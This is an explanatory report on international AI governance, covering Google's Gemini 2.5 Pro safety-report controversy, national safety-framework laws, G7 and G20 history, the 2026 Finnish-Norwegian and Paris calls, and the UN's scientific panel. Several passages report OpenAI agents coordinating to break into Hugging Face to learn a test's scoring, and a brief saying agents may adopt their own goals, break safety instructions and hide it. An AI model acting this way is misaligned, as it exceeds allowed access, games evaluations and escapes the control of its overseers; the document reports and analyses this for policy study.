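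Fortune (2025) reported the missing document on 9 April. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a short model card that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

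On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organised by PauseAI. The signatories included a former defence secretary, Des Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google treat any model the public can use as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests.

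Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the testers included the British institute and the private organisations Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it.

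Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one looks at:

- **Testing before release.** Google had promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It said it had run its own tests beforehand, so it probably kept to the letter of this. The text mentions evaluations by a company's "home government", but defines that as the country of its headquarters, which for Google is the United States.
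- **Public reporting.** Google had promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations publicly. A safety report that appears weeks after the public starts using a model is much less useful, but the text sets no deadline.
- **The role of outsiders.** Google had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and others were involved. It did not say whether the British institute had taken part until five months after the release, and only after journalists and parliamentarians had pressed it. This is the strongest part of the complaint.

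The British government was well placed to judge whether Google had complied, because it had co-hosted the summit and its own institute knew when it had received the model. In July 2025, a member of parliament asked ministers for their assessment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied.

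Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the time of the letter. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That decision may well be consistent with the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

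The criticism may have had some effect. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named the British institute among the organisations given early access.

### From promises to law

Lawmakers have since made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers in several places.

| Law | Applies from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | Under the code, give regulators a framework with measurable risk levels, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
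| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework that includes thresholds, and comply with it |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's law, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit requirement comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, which is binding. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Because Mistral signed, it may have given regulators a framework that the public cannot read.

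The EU code best preserves the promise not to deploy a dangerous model. In California, developers can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but they mostly decide what the frameworks contain and can revise them if they publish the changes and their reasons. Less than two months after the California law took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

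### Did the summit cause the laws?

Work on the laws in Europe and California began before the Seoul summit. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed. In February, California state senator Scott Wiener had introduced a bill that would have required safety protocols. The governor vetoed it in September, and Wiener then wrote SB 53.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), though Google DeepMind had published its framework only four days earlier. Pledges also tend to attract companies that already behave well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of similar promises to the Biden administration, found that early signatories generally scored higher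 than later ones. The researchers suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

The rush before Paris is good evidence that the Seoul summit still made a difference, because five companies are unlikely to have finished their frameworks within about a week of each other without a shared deadline. By the time California passed its law, a dozen companies had frameworks, so legislators could require something that much of the industry had already accepted. California and the EU would probably have regulated frontier AI without Seoul, but their rules might have been different and met more resistance.

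### Voluntary promises and their limits

Speed is the main advantage of voluntary promises. Most companies that published a framework did so within nine months of Seoul, whereas more than four years passed between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and its first duties on developers of general-purpose models. The frameworks also gave companies in the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates common terms for thresholds and safeguards, so outsiders can compare them. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments when the companies signed them, but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

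Before the Seoul summit, governments had reason to doubt that promises alone would be enough. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test models before release, but by April 2024 three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A month later, the governments at Seoul accepted a text that let companies set and revise their own thresholds and judge their own compliance.

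The companies could have asked for an outside reviewer without waiting for a law. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer can turn each commitment into a specific control, a method that auditors already use in finance. For example, a promise to test models before release could become a rule that every release needs a test report dated before it. A reviewer with access to Google's files could have checked in an afternoon whether Gemini 2.5 Pro met that rule.

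In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which the parliamentarians had accused, called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Such a body could set the same thresholds for every company under its authority, so that none could escape a limit by rewriting its own framework.

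## Groups of willing states: the G7, the G20 and the 2026 calls for control of AI

The American watchdog that Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would leave every other government relying on Washington to decide which models are safe. That autumn, leaders of mostly small and medium-sized countries issued two joint appeals for wider controls. They made these appeals outside the G7 and the G20, where leaders of the largest economies already meet every year. Both groups grew out of economic crises, which helps explain why neither has done much about AI.

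### How the G7 and the G20 began

In August 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and by March 1973 the post-war system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed. That month the finance ministers of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany met privately in the White House library to discuss what should replace it. In October Arab oil producers began cutting supplies, and by January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

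Two of those ministers, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Helmut Schmidt, led France and West Germany by the summer of 1974. They had found the private talks more useful than large formal meetings and wanted heads of government to hold similar talks. In November 1975 Giscard invited the leaders of the United States, West Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan to the château of Rambouillet, near Paris. Canada joined the group in 1976 and the European Community in 1977.

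The main result of the six-government summit at Rambouillet was a compromise between France, which wanted to return to fixed exchange rates, and the United States, which wanted markets to set them. One French and one American official had settled the wording in advance. Countries could let their currencies float, but governments would act against erratic swings. Two months later the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had more than 100 members, agreed to change its rules along these lines.

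The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. A financial crisis had spread from Thailand to Indonesia, South Korea and Russia, and the G7 could not manage such crises without the large emerging economies. National leaders first met as the G20 in November 2008, when George W. Bush invited them to Washington after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September. The group already included China, India and Brazil, so governments did not have to negotiate over whom to invite during the crisis.

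### What the G20 delivered in 2009

At their second summit, in London in April 2009, G20 leaders announced $1.1 trillion in support for the world economy. Nearly half was extra money for the IMF to lend to countries in trouble, enough to triple its lending capacity. Japan had already promised $100 billion of the IMF money, so the leaders added less than the total suggests. Still, no government could have tripled the fund's capacity alone, which is good evidence that the meeting mattered.

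| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion (London) | Members provided the money, and a larger permanent credit arrangement took effect in 2011 |
| Create $250 billion in IMF reserves for all members (London) | Done in August 2009 |
| Raise no new trade barriers for a year (Washington, 2008) | Most members broke it within months |
| Give emerging economies a larger share of IMF votes (Pittsburgh, September 2009) | Took effect in January 2016, after long delays in the US Congress |
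| Phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term" (Pittsburgh) | No deadline, and large subsidies remain |

The World Bank found that 17 G20 members had restricted trade by March 2009, four months after promising not to. Each government could gain by protecting its own industries while the others kept their markets open. The IMF promises were for exact sums, and an institution was ready to handle the money, so it was easier to see who had paid.

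The London summit also created the Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial regulators. Its standards have no legal force, but members agree to review one another. Since 2011 it has published a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it for seven years.

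Agreement became harder once the immediate danger had passed. By the Toronto summit in June 2010, some leaders wanted to cut deficits while others wanted to keep spending. Successive hosts also added subjects. Researchers counted 95 commitments from the first summit in 2008, but Hamburg produced 529 in 2017, too many for any later host to follow up. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then divided the members, and the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg.

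The G20 reached another large agreement in Rome in 2021, when its leaders endorsed the 15% minimum corporate tax after years of technical work at the OECD. But Trump withdrew American support on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 the other G7 members agreed to exempt American companies from the tax's main rules. These decisions are a setback for any government that hopes to pay for longer retirements by taxing the profits of automation.

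### How researchers score the promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether members keep their promises, and a sister group does the same for the G20. The researchers extract every commitment from a summit's texts and select about 20 that reflect the main subjects. They define full, partial and no compliance for each one, then check what each member did before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised.

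Suppose G7 leaders promise to make developers report serious AI incidents. To keep the promise, each member must pass a rule and open an office to receive the reports. A year later, five of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) have done both, two have only passed the rule, and one has done nothing. The researchers score these members +1, 0 and −1 respectively, so the average is (5 − 1) / 8 = +0.5. They convert this to a percentage by adding one and dividing by two, which gives 75%.

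That is close to the G7's actual average over its history. The G20's average is a little over 70%, and both groups have tended to score higher in recent years. An earlier study by the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a different method and gave the G7's economic promises from 1975 to 1989 an average of about +0.3, or 65%.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound. The group would score 50% whether all eight members did half of what they promised or four did everything and four did nothing. A measure that takes three years to pass may count as a failure in the first year. The researchers depend largely on public information, so a government that issues many press releases may have an advantage. Vague promises are also easy to keep. In New Delhi in 2023, for example, G20 leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI, which almost any policy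 would satisfy.

For AI, the most serious weakness of the scores is that they count every member equally. If seven members required incident reports and the United States did not, the G7 would score 88%, although most of the companies likely to cause such incidents would not have to report them. A useful score for promises about AI would have to give more weight to the countries where companies build the most capable models.

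### The Hiroshima Process

Japan put AI on the G7 agenda at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process for ministers and officials to work on rules for the most advanced systems. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published 11 guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

The code asks companies to test their models before and after release, report publicly on capabilities and limitations, and share information about incidents. It also asks them to protect their models from theft and help people identify AI-generated content. Unlike the Seoul commitments seven months later, the code does not ask companies to set thresholds at which they must stop.

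The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers so that outsiders can compare them, but does not check whether they are true. Twenty organisations had taken part by September 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but not Meta or xAI. Some participants don't build frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the danger the scheme covers.

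Forty-nine governments had joined a "Friends Group" for the process by May 2024, giving it support well beyond the G7. But the G7 leaders' interest faded. Their statement on AI at Kananaskis, Canada, in 2025 was mostly about helping governments and small businesses adopt it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 technology ministers. The leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process.

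### Évian, June 2026

France hosted the G7 at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Salesforce and several start-ups. They joined the leaders at a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call this unprecedented. France also brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions.

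The leaders adopted nine declarations. Their most specific promises on AI concerned children. They said chatbots should adapt their language to a young user's age, and governments would coordinate against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also wanted compatible rules across advanced economies instead of separate national ones. The aims are sensible, and an outsider could test whether a chatbot treats a 12-year-old differently from an adult.

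Leaders also discussed supply chain security and sharing information about AI incidents. This could have been the most valuable part of the meeting, because OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face about a month later. But the G7 had no working arrangement for such a case, and when some of the same governments met again in November, they were still exploring whether they needed one.

Private companies build the most capable models, so having their executives at the lunch could save months of passing messages through officials. It also gives companies a chance to shape rules before legislatures or the public have seen them. The Évian summit produced no separate list of what each company would do.

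### The G20 in Miami

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and planned the leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December 2026 near Miami. Its initial themes were cutting regulation, securing affordable energy and supply chains, and promoting new technology. AI fits the technology theme, but the aim of cutting regulation makes a joint promise to restrict AI developers unlikely. The United States also declined to invite South Africa, a founding member, and invited Poland instead.

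In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on "AI opportunity" that supports a pro-growth approach, according to Tanner and colleagues. The statement suggests what kind of AI text Washington favours. The countries signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 members after the meeting, including Germany and the Netherlands.

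Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) adds that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20. The group includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier development. Such a broad membership will also make an agreement much harder to reach than another appeal from countries that already agree.

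### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China, which is not in the G7, has proposed its own body. Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues, who in August 2026 still described it as proposed, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai.

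Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. At the July 2026 conference, China's planning commission released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing power, open systems and security. Poorer countries may find this attractive if it brings them equipment and training, which they did not get from the New Delhi declaration. It is too early to say whether it will. Signing the founding agreement shows that a government wants to take part, but the organisation's record will depend on its budget, its staff and what it gives its members.

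The organisation could also make a single global body harder to create. If it and the United States each write standards for their own partners, a developer might have to pass two sets of tests, or might choose the easier set. Two bodies could avoid this by accepting each other's test results. A Chinese-led organisation would also at least give China a reason to put its preferred standards in writing.

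### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 16 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if the heads of three arms companies had warned that they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that he was already contacting other leaders about AI. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, describes how informal these contacts were. Støre texted Carney, who replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

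Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published their appeal on 21 September, during the week when leaders gather at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, which has three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including compulsory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
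2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The third request would require finishing the work that ministers left unfinished after Seoul, because somebody would have to define those thresholds before an institution could act on them. Carney had a similar idea for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms. He may well have had the Financial Stability Board in mind. A comparable body for AI could list the models that need extra safeguards and leave national regulators to impose those safeguards. Such a body would be easier to negotiate than an agency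 with its own inspectors.

The appeal was partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) summarises an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. During an internal test of hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating through a shared message space. Around 700 took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI halted the tests on 19 July, linked them to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

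Compulsory tests before release would not have prevented this, because the incident happened while the company was testing models that it had not put on sale with their full safeguards. The second request, shared incident reporting, is more relevant. Governments that signed could start it among themselves without waiting for the UN, but the text includes no start date. Most of the text's requests are for other people to act, and nothing in it is binding.

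Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, supported the call at launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, including France. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had still not signed. Perspektif points out that von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's members individually.

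### The Paris call

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, mostly by video. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but only the signatories had made them.

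The first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, all of which had already backed the September call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies and four civil society groups: LawZero (led by Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one.

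| Call | Date of count | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian | 21 September | 20, plus the head of the European Commission | None |
| Finnish–Norwegian | 22 September | 21, plus the head of the European Commission | None |
| Finnish–Norwegian | 25 September | 26, plus the head of the European Commission | None |
| Paris | 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| Paris | 10 November | 9 | 9 |

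The Paris call has fewer governments, but its signatories make promises of their own. The strength of each promise depends on its verb.

| Who | Firmer promises | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Offer secure channels for whistleblowers | "Recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip out safeguards |
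| Both | Build a common framework for testing, and publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format | Explore whether a joint mechanism for reporting incidents would help |

The shutdown promise is the most useful of the new promises because it covers models that a company has not released, which is where the Hugging Face incident began. OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July, so noticing a problem early enough may be harder than shutting a model down. The public collection of test results could also be valuable, and outsiders will easily see whether it exists.

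Developers and governments also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment has more force in the EU, which has binding rules, than in the United States, which has no federal standard for companies to breach. An American executive order of June 2026 sets out a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it expressly rules out licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues.

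CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the call was too weak. The call sets no penalties or shared limits on risk, but the lack of deadlines may matter more. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, which pushed several companies to finish their frameworks, but the November 2026 signatories don't have to produce anything by a set date. Mistral could sign again without explaining why it had missed the Seoul deadline.

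The governments seem to have published slightly different texts. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy both list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy leaves the word out. This may just be a slip, but governments have found verification the hardest part of the agenda to accept.

Google, Meta, xAI and China did not sign. Among the G7 governments, Germany, Italy and the United States had not signed as of 10 November. Germany's absence is a little surprising because its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed the September call from the start.

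### What governments can do without the main developers

Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, more or less conceded that an appeal changes little when he was asked about it on the radio. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the frontier of research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

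The treaty against anti-personnel landmines is an encouraging precedent. In October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to agree on a ban within 14 months, outside the UN talks, where any country could block a decision. They finished the text in Oslo, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty has weakened as fear of Russia has grown. Estonia and Latvia left in December 2025 and Finland in January 2026, and all three backed the AI call nine months later.

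No country with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them, so its members have had none to destroy. The landmine treaty achieved more because many of its members owned mines. The AI calls look closer to the nuclear treaty, since most of the signatories have no frontier models to test or shut down.

But they do have other ways to influence the companies that build them, and the strongest is probably access to their markets. The EU has about 450 million people, and developers already accept its rules to sell there. A group that included the EU, Canada, Britain, Japan and Australia could require the same independent tests before sale, and few American companies would want to lose all those customers. A small country acting alone would have less influence, because a company could delay its product there.

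The Netherlands and Japan also have influence over hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. Restricting these exports could slow AI development everywhere, but it would also invite retaliation from the United States, which has used restrictions on the same exports to pressure China. It is therefore hard to imagine either government restricting them to enforce a safety standard.

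Foreign governments can partly bypass the US government by getting American companies to sign commitments directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have now made promises to foreign leaders that the US government has not. If Anthropic gave British, French and Japanese testers the same access before each release, those governments would learn a great deal without a treaty. But the arrangement would leave out Google and Meta, and it would last only as long as Anthropic wanted it to and the US government allowed it.

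A government can join the calls and still work with Washington. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU all joined Pax Silica in June and supported the Finnish–Norwegian appeal in September. They want American chips and also want someone to check American models. Their interest in the chips may limit how hard they press for checks, but membership in Pax Silica gives them regular contact with the officials they need to persuade.

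There is little evidence of any effect so far. After a UN special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the meeting had heeded the September call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. She was assessing her own government's initiative, and she described only the influence of one meeting on another. A shared incident report or a published test result would be better evidence.

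At Rambouillet, six governments settled the difficult question before the IMF's full membership took it up. That worked because the two countries that disagreed, France and the United States, were both among the six. The groups behind the AI calls agree with each other but have not yet reached a deal with the government that disagrees with them. Britain has signed the Paris call and will chair the G20 in 2027, so it could try to arrange such a deal. It would do better to start with incident reports than with a new institution, since Washington has already accepted the idea of an incident channel with Beijing.

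## The United Nations: from the internet summits to the Global Dialogue on AI

In September 2026, Finland and Norway called on UN members to explore creating an international institution for AI. UN members had a similar argument about the internet two decades ago and settled it by creating a forum that meets every year but cannot make decisions. In 2025 they created much the same kind of forum for AI, along with a scientific panel that has so far been more useful.

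### Who controls internet addresses

To open a website, a computer looks up the numerical address that matches the site's name. The lookup depends on a master list of endings such as ".com" and ".fr". If an ending were removed from the list, most people could no longer reach the sites that used it. In 1998 the US government gave the job of coordinating names and numbers to ICANN, a new non-profit organisation in California, but the Commerce Department kept the right to approve every change to the master list.

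Other governments disliked depending on the United States for something so important, and the World Summit on the Information Society gave them a chance to object. The UN held the summit in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005, with about 175 countries taking part each time. Its original purpose was mainly to help poorer countries get online.

China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted governments to oversee the address system together, through the UN or a new body. The United States and most internet companies replied that the system worked well and that governments would bring politics and censorship into it. Leaders could not settle this in Geneva, so they asked Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, to set up a working group. In mid-2005, its 40 members presented four competing models of oversight but agreed to propose a forum where governments, companies and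 campaigners could discuss internet policy.

The United States then announced that it would keep its role. In September the European Union, which Washington had counted as an ally, proposed that governments share oversight. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, wrote to the foreign secretary of Britain, which held the EU presidency, to ask the Europeans to reconsider. Negotiators reached a compromise late on 15 November, the night before the Tunis summit opened.

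The United States kept control of the master list, and ICANN continued in its role. The other governments got an undefined promise of "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy and an annual Internet Governance Forum. The agreed text gave the forum "no oversight function" and made it non-binding.

### The forum after twenty years

The Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Anyone can attend, and a campaigner can question a minister or a company's lawyer on the same panel. Supporters credit contacts made there with helping African countries set up internet exchange points, where local networks swap traffic directly instead of sending it through Europe. Well over a hundred countries and regions now hold their own versions of the forum.

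Critics complain that the meetings cover too many subjects and lead to no decisions, so ministers and chief executives have little reason to come. The forum has also depended on donations, which kept its staff small. Two UN working groups tried between 2013 and 2018 to agree on what governments should do about "enhanced cooperation", but both failed.

The original dispute ended outside the UN. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance increased the pressure on the US government to give up control of the address system. It announced in 2014 that it would do so, and its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016. Supervision passed to a mixed community of companies, engineers, users' groups and governments. American control thus ended 11 years after the objections in Tunis, but the countries that had objected did not get the intergovernmental control they had asked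 for. The forum may have helped by giving these groups a decade of practice in working together, though this would be hard to prove.

In December 2025 the General Assembly reviewed the results of the two summits. It made the forum permanent and asked for proposals to fund it more reliably, but gave it no power to make decisions. Governments evidently thought the forum was worth keeping, but few can have thought it settled much, or they would have fought harder over its mandate.

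### From an advisory report to a resolution

António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI in October 2023. In its final report, in September 2024, the body argued that governments could not leave the technology "to the whims of markets alone", according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Its first recommendation was a group of scientific experts modelled on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. It also proposed a regular policy dialogue and a global fund, but did not recommend a new agency.

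The report's strongest argument was about which countries had been left out. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* repeats the report's finding that 118 countries took part in none of the major initiatives on governing AI, while seven developed countries took part in all of them. The count covered only initiatives outside the UN, so it excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which nearly every country had adopted. It still describes fairly well which countries had taken part when governments discussed the most capable models.

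Later that month, leaders at the UN's Summit of the Future adopted the Pact for the Future, which Just Security describes as a non-binding text with 56 "actions". An annex, the Global Digital Compact, committed them to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Diplomats then spent 11 months negotiating how these would work. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up a panel of 40 scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that meets once a year, rather than twice, as the advisory body had suggested. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, called the arrangement a "symbolic triumph", according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*.

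### How the panel works

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Guterres chose 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A week later in New Delhi, Guterres said the panel would help "make human control a technical reality", according to SpaceDaily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026).

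The 40 members serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They come from 37 countries. No country may have more than two members, and only the United States, China and Germany have two. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

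UN officials provide the panel's staff but do not direct its scientific work or approve its findings. As with the International AI Safety Report, this means the panel can publish faster than the IPCC, but it also makes the members' interests more important. Joëlle Barral, for example, works at Google DeepMind. Without members from AI companies, the panel would know less about how those companies build their models, but readers need to know who these members are when the panel assesses their employers.

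Under the resolution, the panel's reports should be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and the panel can study AI only in the "non-military domain". Excluding military AI probably made the resolution easier for military powers to accept, but military and non-military uses are hard to separate. For example, the panel can study an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a hospital's computers, but not an army's deliberate use of the same agent to do so. It also cannot study autonomous weapons, which some leaders consider the most urgent danger.

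### What the panel has reported

The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. The panel describes the report as preliminary, with a full one to follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Members broadly agree with the report but do not have to endorse every point.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. Like the International AI Safety Report, it also warned that models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further. The panel thought faster progress would make losing control more likely, because systems that might eventually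 outsmart people are harder to control.

It was much less certain about work. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen employment fall by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. Forecasts for the whole economy differ enormously:

| Type of forecast | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Cautious | Less than 1% added to productivity over ten years |
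| Intermediate | National income 5–7% higher after ten years |
| Full automation | Output roughly ten times higher, much lower real wages, and labour's share of income falling from about 60% towards zero |

In the last scenario, labour's share of income collapses once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The panel asks what would then happen to countries that mainly tax wages. The same problem makes long retirements hard to fund in an automated economy. It matters that a UN body has raised it, but the panel warns of it only briefly and lists it among subjects that may deserve deeper study.

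The report has little on the more distant future. A single entry on long-term trajectories mentions agents that improve themselves, exponential acceleration of the technology, and AI combining with biotechnology and quantum computing. The main text uses "superintelligence" only in a list of terms that people have applied to AI. The findings on health concern screening, diagnosis and access to care, and the report does not consider what would happen if people lived much longer. A preliminary report written in a few months could not cover everything, but no other UN body is likely to study these subjects together if the panel doesn't.

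### The brief on OpenAI's agents

Resolution 79/325 also lets the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publish short briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, two months after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In the panel's summary of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control. An AI system must have a goal its developers did not intend, be able to pursue it, and work in an environment that lets it do so. He says all three came together that summer in a real system, outside the laboratory.

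The brief gives two explanations for the incident. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The difference matters for policy. If poor security was the main cause, companies can fix most of the problem by better isolating their test systems from the internet. But if training was the cause, a more capable agent may find a way around that isolation.

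The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to relax. It also warned against "apocalyptic" language about AI, according to *Facts Over Fear* (2026), an AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle. These positions are consistent because a danger can be serious without being certain or imminent.

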